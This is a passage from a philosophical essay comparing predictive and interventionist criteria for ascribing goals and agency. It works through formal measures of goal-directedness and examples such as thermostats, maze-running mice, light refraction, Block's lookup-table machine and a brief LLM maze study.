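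Orseau and colleagues find little reason to prefer either "if it's cold, start heating" or "keep the temperature near the setting" as a description of the thermostat, because the two are about equally simple. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the thermostat scores 0.69 for each choice, since it always does the right thing for a room that should be at 20 degrees. If we swap the heater for a cooler, it always does the wrong thing but still scores 0.69, because the measure gives perfect failure the same score as perfect success. It scores 0 only if we combine the two situations in equal numbers, so that it is right half the time.

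Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat is not an agent because it doesn't adapt to the cooler. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which builds on that definition, calls the thermostat reactive and says any model of what heating does is in its design. Its designers would have adapted to the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count them and the thermostat together as an agent, which responds correctly with either a heater or a cooler.

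We can check this by applying Orseau and colleagues' formula to 20 trials, divided equally between cold and warm rooms and between heaters and coolers. If the only candidate goal is keeping the room at 20 degrees, the formula gives the thermostat alone a 0.03% probability of being an agent and the thermostat with its designers a 98% probability.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That may be true, but it makes the verdict depend on where we draw the boundary. A plumber who chose the rock to fit the pipe would also form an agent with it. In Kenton and colleagues' own example of a thermometer, their algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision if the model includes it. If the model leaves the blueprint out, the algorithm labels the thermometer itself as a decision, made for the sake of correct readings.

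Abel and colleagues argue from such cases that agency always depends on a frame of reference, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. That seems too strong, because someone who wants to know whether a thermostat will cope with a new boiler has a good reason to leave its designers out of the frame: they won't be in the house to adjust it.

### A policy that can read

Orseau and colleagues' example of a fixed policy is a neural network from AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. The network can choose good moves without looking ahead. Describing how it works would mostly mean listing a lot of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. Kenton and colleagues would say that the trained network isn't an agent, because it would keep playing the same way if its moves began to have different effects. They would count the network and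 its training process together as an agent, because training would have produced a different network if the moves had had different effects.

This verdict is less clear for a fixed policy that can take in new information about its circumstances. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because we can tell them that their actions will have different effects. A language model can also act on what it reads, without any change to its weights.

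In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square. In mazes where a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model collected it in only 17% of runs, though 75% of its mistaken moves were still towards the key.

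We could say that the model did not adapt its policy, because it has one fixed policy for turning maps into moves and only the map was different. Or we could say that it adapted when collecting the key stopped bringing the goal any closer. Abel and colleagues show that this ambiguity arises for every policy, because we have to decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The second description is more useful to someone who wants to know what the model will do when they rearrange the maze.

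### Comparing the two definitions

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both the adaptation test and the later score, and an appendix to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* explains why they and their colleagues prefer the score in most respects. Their main complaint is that the adaptation test relies on mechanism variables, but nobody has defined what makes something a mechanism. We can draw the same mouse with or without these variables, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in only one of the drawings, while the score is the same for both.

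Repeated trials partly answer this. A variable is ordinary if the mouse can observe it anew in each trial, and belongs to the mechanism if the mouse can learn it only from earlier trials. Under this distinction, a mouse that sees the cheese and follows it isn't yet an agent. To test for agency, the experimenter has to change something that lasts across trials, for instance by making a step to the left carry the mouse to the right.

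Kenton and colleagues' algorithm also needs the model to contain a variable for the mouse's goal, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' later method adds the goal as a hypothesis and measures how well it predicts what the mouse does. The resulting score comes in degrees, which fits Dennett's view better than the algorithm's yes-or-no result. The score is also easier to calculate, although MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to become unmanageable for large problems. Their method also requires running other policies in the same surroundings, so a record of what the system did isn't enough.

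MacDermott and colleagues concede that the score has one serious drawback, because it covers only the circumstances in which somebody measured it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different parts of a maze. The researchers suggest that also calculating the score under interventions might fix this, but they leave that for later work. Their list of comparisons doesn't mention that the older algorithm can separate ends from means, which the score sometimes can't.

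The two tests therefore have different weaknesses, and it would be useful to find a real system on which they give different results. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run both tests on the same system. Arghal and colleagues come fairly close, because they compare a model's moves with the best possible moves and also change the maze, but they use neither test's definition.

### Changing the effects or changing the target

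Kenton and colleagues' test uses interventions, but it isn't a formal version of Levin's criterion. The experimenter changes what the system's actions bring about and checks whether its policy changes in response, whereas Levin's criterion involves changing the system's stored target and checking whether it works towards the new one. Levin counts a thermostat as minimally goal-directed because it has a set-point, but Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent.

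The two tests can disagree because turning a thermostat's dial is not evidence of agency under "Discovering Agents". That rewrites the thermostat's policy directly, whereas the paper's algorithm looks for policies that change in response to something else. A mouse is the opposite case, since it may pass this test easily even though nobody knows how to alter its brain so that it likes carrots instead of cheese.

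If the mouse passes their test, an experimenter has some control over it. Anyone who knows that the mouse follows the odds can get it to go left by moving the cheese, which won't work on a mouse that always turns right. But this control isn't enough to meet Levin's criterion, because a behaviourist using the rule that trained the pigeon would move the cheese too.

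## Does good prediction already include control?

An experimenter who moves the cheese to steer a mouse relies on a prediction about where the mouse will go. This suggests that Dennett's criterion and Levin's might be equivalent. If a goal-level model correctly predicts what a system will do under every possible intervention, then anyone who wants to control the system only has to carry out the intervention whose predicted result they like best. In the notation of the barometer example, they know P(behaviour | do(x)) for every intervention x, and they choose the x that maximizes the probability of the behaviour they want.

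Control also implies some ability to predict, though this implication is weaker than the one from prediction to control. If someone reliably steers a mouse by using a model, the model must be partly right about the results of their interventions, but its predictions can be crude. A model that gives the mouse a 60% chance of following the cheese leads to the same choice as one that gives it 95%, and the model can be very poor at predicting anything that doesn't involve cheese.

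The inference from prediction to control has two premises. The first is that the model's predictions hold under intervention, not only in circumstances where someone has observed the system. The second is that a person who has all these predictions needs nothing else in order to choose.

### Two mice that both turn right

Two mice each start between two squares and can see which square has cheese. One mouse, the follower, goes to whichever square has the cheese, while the other, the right-turner, goes right whatever it sees. If the cheese is always on the right, nobody can tell the mice apart by watching. Both then get the maximum of 0.69 for wanting cheese on MacDermott and colleagues' predictive score.

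Suppose somebody wants to send both mice to the left. If they think both mice want cheese, they will put the cheese on the left. The follower will go left, but the right-turner will still go right. The goal-level model correctly predicted all of the right-turner's earlier moves, but it is useless for steering that mouse.

The score changes once the cheese sometimes appears on the left. If the cheese is on the right in a proportion q of trials, the right-turner reaches it in a proportion q of trials, and its score for wanting cheese is

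q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + ln 2.

| Trials with the cheese on the right | Follower | Right-turner |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |

When the cheese is on each side equally often, assuming that the right-turner wants cheese predicts its moves no better than a coin toss, so the two criteria give the same result for both mice. They gave different results earlier only because we had scored the predictions over too narrow a range of circumstances.

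Intermediate scores can be ambiguous. A mouse that wants cheese but goes the wrong way one time in five scores 0.19 wherever the cheese is. The right-turner also scores 0.19 when the cheese is on the right in 80% of trials. Moving the cheese would steer the first mouse four times in five, but it would never steer the right-turner.

The range can widen without intervention, because the cheese may move by itself, but waiting for that is slow. If the cheese turns up on the left in only 1% of trials, someone who watches 100 trials has a 37% chance of never seeing it there. An experimenter can put it there on the first trial.

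Watching can also mislead in a way that more trials won't correct. Suppose a lamp always hangs over the cheese, and a third mouse goes to the light. Even when the cheese is on each side equally often, this mouse scores 0.69 for wanting cheese. Yet, as with the barometer, moving the cheese without the lamp won't change where the mouse goes. If the experimenter places the lamp and the cheese independently at random, the mouse's score for wanting cheese falls to 0 and its score for wanting light stays at 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones in this way. A spurious goal predicts behavior well in some circumstances, perhaps because it coincides with the true goal there, but fails to do so when the circumstances change.

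Dennett could accept all this without changing his view. He already meant the intentional stance to cover interventions, so his criterion was broader than the scores.

### Predicting what nobody has tried

Anyone who says that a model predicts correctly under every intervention is extrapolating, because nobody will test all the possible interventions. Even if an experimenter can set only 20 things about a mouse's surroundings, each in one of two ways, there are more than a million combinations.

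The essay *Gears vs Behavior* describes how such an extrapolation can fail. A closed box has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Contestants get hundreds of thousands of measurements and compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, and the organisers keep back 30% of the data to test them. The winning program is extremely precise. But a switch on top of the box disconnects the gears, and nobody has ever thrown it. The program doesn't help predict what the switch does, though a person who opened the box could see it. The test couldn't have revealed this problem, because the organisers' data was collected under the same circumstances as the contestants'.

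That seems to favour mechanism-level models, but the essay's historical example is more favourable to models based on goals. In almost a century of records, unemployment was low when inflation was high. A government might have concluded that it could keep unemployment low permanently by printing money. In the 1970s central banks pursued more inflation, but people came to expect it and changed their behaviour, and several countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. The economist Robert Lucas made the failure famous in a 1976 critique of using such statistical patterns to choose policies.

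Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted the breakdown. Their models were made up of individual people who form expectations about prices and make decisions based on them. So the models that stayed accurate under the new policy described the economy by its mechanism, but described the people within that mechanism by what they wanted and believed. Economists could predict the result of a policy that the records didn't cover because they ascribed goals to people.

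This is good evidence that a goal-level model can sometimes be extended to untried interventions when the system with the goals adjusts to new information. The evidence does not apply to the right-turner, whose supposed goal was only a summary of where the cheese had been.

### What accurate predictions leave out

Even someone whose goal-level model is right about every intervention may be unable to carry any of them out. Suppose two laboratories share a perfect model of the same mouse, but one can offer it cheese and the other can only watch. They would predict the mouse's behavior equally well, but only the laboratory with cheese could steer it.

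A defender of the argument can reply that "control" should mean control by somebody with the right equipment. That is reasonable for cheese, which anyone can buy, but less reasonable when nobody knows what the right equipment would be. A model may correctly predict that a mouse with no fear of cats would walk past one to reach the cheese, yet provide no way to remove the fear, which we would need to control the mouse by this means.

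Dennett's Martian physicists could calculate the result of any intervention on a human being, so they could have all the control they wanted without ascribing a single goal. Control can therefore count in favour of a goal-level model only if the model reduces the effort that control takes, and choosing an intervention can take a very different amount of effort from predicting its result.

Suppose that a detailed simulation of the mouse's nerves needs a minute to predict the result of one combination of the same 20 two-way settings. An experimenter who wants the mouse to go left and has no idea where to start would need about two years to simulate every combination. With a goal-level model, the experimenter can start from the desired result and put cheese on the left, because the mouse goes where it sees cheese. The goal-level model saves much more time in choosing what to do, about two years,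 than in making a single prediction, where it saves a minute.

Other models are easy to run forwards and very hard to run backwards. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any text into a short code that is meant to be irreversible in practice. Anyone with the program can predict the code for any text. But to get one particular 60-bit code, they would have to try about 10¹⁸ texts, which takes some 36 years at a billion a second. So choosing the intervention isn't always a trivial last step. Nobody ascribes goals to a hash function, though, so this isn't an example of a goal-level model that predicts well and controls badly.

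Choosing from a list also requires the right intervention to be on the list. The contestants' program had no variable for the switch on the gearbox. A model that perfectly describes the follower in terms of cheese and squares wouldn't help anyone discover that the smell of a cat would send it home. This difficulty disappears if there are predictions for *every* intervention, as the argument requires, but then somebody must already have thought of every intervention. Levin values goal-level models largely because they help people think of interventions.

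The two criteria are therefore much closer when predictions have to hold under intervention, but they remain distinct. To control a system, someone with an accurate model of it still needs a means of acting on it, a practical way to choose among actions, and a good idea of what to try.

### Explaining by what would have been different

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about explanation. On James Woodward's theory, a cause explains an effect if intervening to change the cause would change the effect. We can therefore use a good explanation to work out what would have happened if things had been different. In 2018 the philosopher Michael Rescorla applied this theory to psychology. He holds that psychologists explain what people perceive and do by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had changed various factors, including those people's mental states.

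Many of Rescorla's examples come from theories on which the visual system combines the light reaching the eye with its prior expectations. A shaded disc that is brighter at the top, for example, could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Suppose the visual system treats bumps and dents as equally common and gives light from above a probability of 90%. It should then give a bump a probability of 90%. If training lowered the expectation of light from above to 40%, it should favour a dent, with a probability of 60%. Rescorla counts experiments that shift people's expectations about lighting as interventions on a mental state, even though the theory includes nothing about nerve cells.

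If he is right, there is little difference between prediction and control in psychology, because explaining what someone sees by their expectation already commits us to a claim about what would happen if somebody changed that expectation.

Rescorla contrasted this view with that of philosophers who think explanations should describe mechanisms. He argued that these philosophers would have to deny that the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, explains anything, because it relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature without mentioning molecules. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, replied for the mechanists that his argument misses the distinction between explaining an event and explaining a regularity.

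In Siegel and Craver's example, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. Suppose the balloon starts at 20°C, its pressure hardly changes, and it bursts when its volume has grown by a tenth. By the gas law, it bursts at about 49°C. Siegel and Craver agree that the law helps to explain why the balloon popped, because Anna can change the volume by changing the temperature. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only describes the expansion more exactly. They compare giving the law as an answer to saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue".

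They treat theories of vision the same way. Such a theory can explain why someone saw a bump, but not why the visual system follows the rules of probability. Similarly, "it wanted the cheese and saw it on the left" explains why the follower mouse went left this morning, but not why it goes after cheese at all.

Rescorla had already granted that the physics of molecules can add to the gas law's explanatory power, but he held that the law explains something without it. So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Siegel and Craver also report Woodward's suggestion that the facts about a mechanism are conditions that must hold for the generalisation to be true. They accept this, but point out that many other conditions must hold too.

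Woodward's suggestion helps show that a model can support control without describing a system's parts. Anna, for example, can pop a balloon without knowing about molecules. The model must still describe causes, and Siegel and Craver use this requirement to distinguish the gas law from a mere correlation, such as the one between barometer readings and storms. Knowing the mechanism helps later, when someone needs to work out the conditions under which a law or a goal-level model will fail.

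Siegel and Craver also warn that an intervention can work without the experimenter understanding why. A surgeon might remove part of a brain and find that the patient can no longer complete a memory from a hint, when the real cause was swelling in the area next to it. The surgeon can change the behaviour but is wrong about why the intervention works. An experimenter who successfully steers a tissue or an animal by ascribing a goal to it could be wrong in the same way.

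### Many goals for one pattern of behaviour

Knowing exactly how a system responds to its surroundings may not be enough to determine its goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows what a system would do after any sequence of inputs. The theorist ascribes to the system a belief about what environment it is in and a goal of bringing about some event at least once. In their account, this ascription is permissible if the system's behaviour would be the best possible way to bring about that event in that environment. The believed environment need not resemble the real one.

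On this definition every system has at least one permissible ascription. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves the stronger result that for every system that doesn't behave randomly, some combination of goal and believed environment makes its actual behaviour the *only* best choice. It is always enough to ascribe to the system the belief that it will lose all hope of success if it ever acts differently. The right-turner, for example, would believe that a single left turn makes success impossible, and the ascription to Dennett's lectern works the same way.

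MacDermott and colleagues face the same problem. A system that doesn't behave randomly gets the maximum score for a suitable goal about its own actions, so the right-turner scores 0.69 for wanting to turn right. They avoid this by using goals about something other than the system's actions, such as the square where the mouse ends up. The right-turner still scores 0.69 for wanting to be in the right-hand square, but an experimenter can now test the ascription by turning the mouse to face the other way at the start. A mouse that wants that square will then turn left.

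The trivial ascriptions, like the lectern's imaginary desire, don't make prediction any easier, so they don't count against the predictive criterion. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to tell which ascriptions are better or more natural, and they suspect that the answer has to do with limits on a system's memory and reasoning.

Sensible rivals are a bigger problem. In an example adapted from McGregor and colleagues, a space probe must collect at least one rock sample but can't tell whether it has. Its first attempt works 90% of the time. If the attempt worked, the probe can get another sample only at site A, and if it failed, only at site B. The best plan is always to go to B, which raises the chance of getting at least one sample from 90% to 100%. Going to A could only add an unneeded second sample.

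An observer who sees the probe head for B might say either that it believes its first attempt failed, or that it knows the attempt probably succeeded but wants only one sample, and so plans for the one case in which its choice matters. Both explanations predict the same move. McGregor and colleagues prove that, as long as nothing limits the system's reasoning, it is always permissible to ascribe beliefs of the first kind, which the system updates as though it had not yet succeeded. They also show that the observer can instead keep ordinary updating by changing the ascribed goal so that only the first success counts.

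### Looking for the goal inside

If outward behaviour doesn't settle the matter, we can look inside the system. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether we can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't directly see the state of the world.) They set aside Dennett's question of whether ascribing goals improves our predictions, and they assume that we already know how the internal states change, which they admit is a strong assumption.

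Their worked example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. They interpret it as the probability, according to the machine, that the world is in the first of two hidden conditions. Say the number is 0.5. On the model of the world that they ascribe to the machine, there is then a 45% chance that the first condition will hold at the next step. A certain signal is 90% likely in that condition and 40% likely in the other. If the signal arrives, Bayes' rule gives

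(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648,

and the machine's number does move to 0.648. If it had moved anywhere else, the interpretation would have failed. The machine's actions must also be the best ones for the ascribed goal, given these beliefs.

The beliefs only have to be consistent with one another. They can be entirely wrong about the machine's real surroundings, and McGregor and colleagues note that such interpretations, where they exist, are not unique. The interpretations also don't make prediction easier, because anyone who can check for consistency already knows how the machine works. Biehl and Virgo's test therefore can't replace either criterion, but it does link beliefs to particular internal states, which an experimenter needs in order to intervene on them.

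A simple robot mouse shows how that could help. It stores two numbers, v and s. The first, v, is +1 if the mouse likes cheese and −1 if it dislikes it. The second, s, is +1 if the mouse believes its steering is normal and −1 if it believes its steering is reversed. The mouse turns towards the cheese whenever v × s is positive. Its steering is in fact normal, but a mouse with s = −1 never learns this.

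A mouse with v = +1 and s = +1 likes cheese and goes to it. A mouse with v = −1 and s = −1 hates cheese but goes to it because it thinks turning towards the cheese will carry it away. The two behave identically wherever an experimenter puts the cheese. But if someone sets s to +1 in both, the first still goes to the cheese and the second flees. So intervening on an internal state can sometimes distinguish between ascriptions that moving the cheese cannot.

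It works here because the robot mouse stores the two numbers separately and we know what each is for. In an unfamiliar system, we would have to find that out. We could reasonably call s a belief if evidence about the steering changed it, and v a desire if feeding the mouse changed it. If the mouse stored only the product, nothing inside it would make one description truer than the other.

Experimenters can recover some of a system's beliefs without examining its internals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives an algorithm that changes the causes of an outcome and records how an agent adapts its decision. In one example, the agent is a doctor whose patients have diseases that nobody can observe directly. Suppose the doctor believes that 60% of patients have one disease and 40% have another, and must choose a single drug for everyone. If somebody cures a growing share of the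 first group, and the doctor knows it, the doctor should switch drugs once a third of that group is well. An observer who sees when the doctor switches can infer that the doctor believed the original ratio was three to two.

In simulations, the algorithm recovered the causal structure accurately even when the agents' decisions were somewhat suboptimal. But we have to take the doctor's goal as given, because a doctor who wanted to harm patients and mixed up the two drugs could switch between them at exactly the same point.

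Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because they doubt that looking inside a system will help much. Systems built differently can pursue the same goal, so there may be no common internal sign of it. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights, but it did no better than chance.

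That result is weak evidence about what an experimenter could find out. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that it may reflect the limits of the program they used. The program only read the weights and never changed one to test the effect. Running a network would have shown anyone which task it had learned.

Their other examples pose more of a problem for anyone hoping to find a goal and rewrite it. They cite recordings from mice in which brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task, and they take this to mean that a mouse can reach its goal without explicitly representing it. They also imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. No state inside that mouse represents cheese itself, but an experimenter could still find out what it responds to by offering it yellow soap, and then use the soap to steer it.

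More generally, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They propose studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations of many agents, without ascribing intentions to the agents. They concede that goal-directedness scores may still be useful in some settings.

Simulation would test the system in more circumstances, which is also how we can tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that only turns right. The argument is also weaker than it looks once we can change the context. "It wants cheese" and "it turns right" described the mouse equally well only until somebody moved the cheese, and the observer didn't decide what the mouse did next. There may be pairs of ascriptions that no intervention, inside or outside the system, could separate. Rajcic and Søgaard seem to be right that there is nothing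 further to measure in those cases, but two people who disagreed about such a pair would also expect the same result from any intervention.

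## Goal models that predict well but suggest no new intervention

Moving the cheese settled the case of the mouse that always turned right, because it failed to steer the mouse and also made the goal-level model's predictions wrong. A goal-level model is harder to judge when its predictions hold up but it gives nobody a new way to change the system.

A goal model can predict well but suggest no new intervention for three unrelated reasons. First, the system may be out of reach, as with a general who died two hundred years ago. Second, people with a mechanism-level model may already know every intervention that the goal model suggests, as with a ray of light that takes the quickest path. Third, people may be able to intervene, but the goal model leads them to do it in the wrong place, as when a surgeon operates on the head of a puppet that a computer on Mars controls.

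### A general out of reach

Suppose a historian concludes that a general wanted above all to protect the port that supplied his army. An archive then turns up with the general's orders for eight forgotten engagements, each of which required him to choose one bank of a river. Before reading each order, the historian predicts the choice from the general's aim, the map and the scouts' reports, and is right all eight times. Coin tosses would get all eight right about once in 256 attempts. Nobody has a rival model based on the general's brain, because nobody recorded its activity.

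The general therefore had goals by the predictive criterion. In *Get Real*, a reply to his critics, Dennett (1994) wrote that "prediction and retrodiction are all one to the intentional stance". He added that the stance wouldn't be very useful if people couldn't also rely on it in real time, as the general's enemies had to.

Read literally, the intervention criterion gives the opposite result. Nobody can now change what the general did, so the goal-level model offers no better ways of changing his behaviour than its rivals do. This result has some merit if, as Levin holds, ascribing goals means offering a list of procedures for managing a system, since nobody needs such a list for the dead. But it would be very odd if the general's death meant that he had never wanted to protect the port.

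An obvious fix is to count interventions that people could have made at the time. An enemy who knew what the general wanted could have lit fires in an empty camp near the port and drawn him away from a river crossing. If the archive shows that somebody tried this and it worked, the historian has the result of an actual intervention.

But a castaway who died alone on an island had no enemies to trick her, and she surely wanted to be rescued. To count her as an agent, we have to include interventions that were merely possible, such as putting a false sail on the horizon. We then rely on claims about what she would have done, which nobody can now test on her.

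In *Interpretivism*, Alex Byrne describes a walker who glimpses a rabbit in tall grass, gives no sign of having seen it, and forgets it before the walk is over. Byrne argues that the walker definitely believed there was a rabbit ahead, if only because he would have said so had he met a rabbit hunter soon afterwards. Nothing he actually did reveals the belief. Byrne uses the example against Dennett, and it does show that the predictive criterion has to cover what a system would have done as well as what it did.

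The problem is more serious for Levin, because he wants experiments to settle how much agency a system has. He could answer that experiments on living subjects support claims about dead ones. If officers in a war game fall for false reports about a threatened port, the general would probably have fallen for them too. This assumes that he was the same sort of system as the officers, and Levin warns that neither a system's origin nor its composition is a definitive guide to its agency. The inference is safe enough for a human being, but it would be much weaker for an extinct animal that left only tracks and has no close living relatives.

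If we count only interventions that somebody can still make, the two criteria disagree in principle, since no improvement in technique will let anyone intervene on the general now. The criteria agree that he had goals if we count all possible interventions, including those nobody can make any more. The second reading is better, because what he wanted didn't depend on whether anyone could interfere later.

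### Light on the quickest path

A ray of light bends when it passes from air into glass. According to the University of Virginia's *Fermat’s Principle of Least Time*, Pierre de Fermat showed that any other path between the same two points would take longer. Taking the fastest path sounds like a goal, and people have described light's behavior in terms of goals since ancient times. MathPages' *Stationary Paths* reports that Hero of Alexandria explained reflection by what light "prefers".

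Light travels more slowly in glass, so it saves time by going a little further in air and less far in glass. The physicist Ken Intriligator (2015), in *Phys 4D Lecture outline*, compares it to a lifeguard who crosses sand and then water to reach a swimmer. Suppose we move the point where the ray enters the glass a small distance d along the surface, towards the ray's destination. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles that the ray makes with a line perpendicular to the surface, the path in air grows by d sin θ₁ and the path in glass shrinks by d sin θ₂. On the quickest path, the time lost equals the time saved:

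d sin θ₁ / v₁ = d sin θ₂ / v₂.

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of light in air and glass. A material's refractive index, n, is the speed of light in empty space divided by its speed in the material, so the equation becomes Snell's law:

n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂.

Intriligator also derives the law without mentioning travel time. In this derivation, light's momentum is proportional to n. A flat surface doesn't change the momentum along it, which is proportional to n sin θ, so n sin θ must be the same on both sides. By either method, a ray that meets glass with an index of 1.5 at 45 degrees continues at 28 degrees.

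Both descriptions lead a lens maker to the same design. Suppose a thin lens, flat on one side, must focus parallel light at a point 500 millimetres away. A ray that crosses the lens 20 millimetres from its centre travels about 0.4 millimetres further to that point than the central ray. Both rays must take the same time, so the lens must delay the central one. Each millimetre of this glass delays light as much as an extra half millimetre of air, so the lens should be 0.8 millimetres thicker at the centre than where the other ray crosses.

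The lens maker instead uses Snell's law to work out how steeply the glass must slope to bend each ray towards the point. The slope is 0.08 at 20 millimetres from the centre and falls steadily to 0 at the centre. An average slope of 0.04 over 20 millimetres again gives 0.8 millimetres.

Neither criterion gives us a reason to say that light has a goal. The least-time principle predicts the same path as Snell's law, and a designer using either would make the same lens. Dennett denies that a lectern has beliefs because ascribing them doesn't help us predict what it does, and ascribing a goal to light likewise gives no predictive advantage over the physics.

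Bennett approves of goal talk that brings together otherwise unrelated episodes. Giving light the goal of saving time would bring together straight travel, reflection and refraction, but the physics of waves does this as well. Light also doesn't always save time. If a lamp and an eye are inside a round mirror 2 metres across, on opposite sides of the centre and each half a metre from it, some of the light reaches the eye by bouncing off the parts of the mirror that are equally far from both. That path is 2.24 metres, the longest possible with a single bounce. Light paths share the property that a tiny change of route makes almost no difference to the travel time, which is hard to think of as a goal.

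Fermat's principle led to a new prediction, that light travels more slowly in denser materials. René Descartes had derived the law of refraction by assuming the opposite, and MathPages adds that Fermat suspected the law itself might be wrong. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light is slower in water than in air, which supported Fermat's prediction but did not provide a new way to change light's path.

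Even if the principle had led somebody to a new kind of lens, physicists using other models would eventually have thought of it too, and that would hardly have changed whether light has a goal. Which model first leads people to an intervention depends on the order in which they have their ideas. A novel intervention therefore can't be what makes something have a goal, though it can be good evidence for a goal-level model.

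The two criteria differ more clearly for a chess computer than for light. The computer's programmer may already know every change that an opponent could think of, so the goal-level model gives the programmer no new ideas, though it still makes the next move much easier to predict. But the model also saves the programmer time in choosing a change, and the intervention criterion requires only better ways of changing a system, not new ones. The criteria therefore differ here by degree, depending on how much effort each model saves.

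### Levin's bowling ball

Levin writes that a kind of minimal goal-directedness runs through all of physics. In the Levin Lab's FAQ, he says that even bowling balls have "nano-goals" because they follow least-action laws. Like Fermat's principle, these laws pick out a path, but they use a quantity called action instead of travel time. His example is an engineer building a roller coaster, who has to get the car up the hill but can rely on it to come down by itself.

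This is hard to reconcile with his refusal to say that a thermos knows anything, which he based on a comparison with thermodynamics. The same comparison counts against ascribing a goal to the roller-coaster car. If the car drops 20 metres, elementary physics gives its speed at the bottom as √(2 × 9.8 × 20), or about 20 metres a second, ignoring friction, while "it wants to get down" gives no speed. Soup also cools without anybody's help, so if it is enough that the engineer can walk away, the soup has a nano-goal of reaching room temperature.

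Levin could accept that. He doesn't contradict himself, because he denies the thermos knowledge but credits the ball only with a goal. However, he uses a different test for each, asking whether a model of the thermos's knowledge does better than its rival, but only whether the ball can be left alone. In the same FAQ, he says that people focus on a bowling ball's landscape to predict and control it, which someone with a mechanism-level model would do anyway. A car released from rest 20 metres up won't get over a 21-metre hill, even if there is a 100-metre drop on the other side, and it won't look for a way round.

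The appeal to least action also doesn't cover every system. The University of Oregon's *Fermat* (2024) warns that physicists can't restate certain systems in this way, such as those with friction or drag. A real bowling ball is subject to both, and it would be strange if whether it had a goal depended on how rough the lane was.

Levin has a better argument from gradual development. Every person grew from a single cell, and anyone who thinks that the person has goals but the cell had none must explain when the goals appeared. This is a good reason to measure goals on a continuous scale, but not to put everything above zero, because a quantity can grow gradually from zero. On MacDermott and colleagues' score, for example, a mouse that moves at random gets 0, and one that heads for the cheese a little more reliably gets slightly more.

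If we use either criterion to compare models, the ball scores 0. Levin's "not 0" comes from his separate view that goals have no lower limit in nature. The difference is tiny in practice because he would control the ball exactly as a physicist would.

### The puppet and the lookup table

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. As Byrne explains, the computer has a vast but finite list of rules for what a typical human would do, given each possible history and current stimulation. The Body, as Peacocke called it, therefore behaves just as a person would. Peacocke held that it is "just a Martian marionette" and has no beliefs or desires.

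In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a similar machine for typed conversation. Its programmers list every conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time somebody types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next sentence. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it displays is its programmers'.

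Nobody could build this table in practice. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He also describes a smaller version that stores only one reply to each remark. If the questioner types half the sentences, that version still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible.

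Anyone can predict the behaviour of both systems from the intentional stance. If it's raining, the Body will probably take an umbrella. If someone tells the machine that Bertha's nephew has missed his train, it will print the sort of thing a worried aunt would say. People can also steer both systems by giving them information and reasons. At first, both criteria therefore support ascribing goals to the Body and the machine. Only some interventions show how these systems differ from a person.

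| Intervention | Human being | The Body, run from Mars | Block's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell it something false but plausible | Acts on it | Acts on it | Replies accordingly |
| Give it a good reason to change its plans | May change them | May change them | May say it has changed them |
| Put it in a room that blocks radio | Carries on | Collapses | Carries on |
| Change one stored item | Can change many responses | Changes one response, and only if someone does it on Mars | Changes one reply |
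| Continue beyond the programmers' list | Has no such list | Stops | Stops |

Blocking the radio shows where the Body's controller is, but not whether the Body has goals. If a person's brain were in a laboratory and controlled their limbs by radio, their body would also collapse when the radio was blocked. Distance would also reveal that Peacocke's Body is controlled remotely. Radio signals take at least three minutes to reach Mars, so the Body could never catch a ball. Byrne thinks neither the distance nor the Martians matter. He argues that our opinion of the Body's mental life should stay the same if someone shrank the computer and put it in the Body's skull.

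If a live operator replaced the computer, the Body would resemble a two-way radio, which replies sensibly only because somebody at the other end hears the questions and thinks of answers. Block contrasts such a radio with his own machine, whose programmers never receive the questioner's remarks. The operator has goals, and we could distinguish them from the Body's apparent goals by creating a situation in which the two have different things to lose. If someone offered the Body a fortune to jump off a high roof, the operator might accept, since only the Body would be hurt. A model that gave the Body an ordinary person's wish to live would then wrongly predict that it would refuse.

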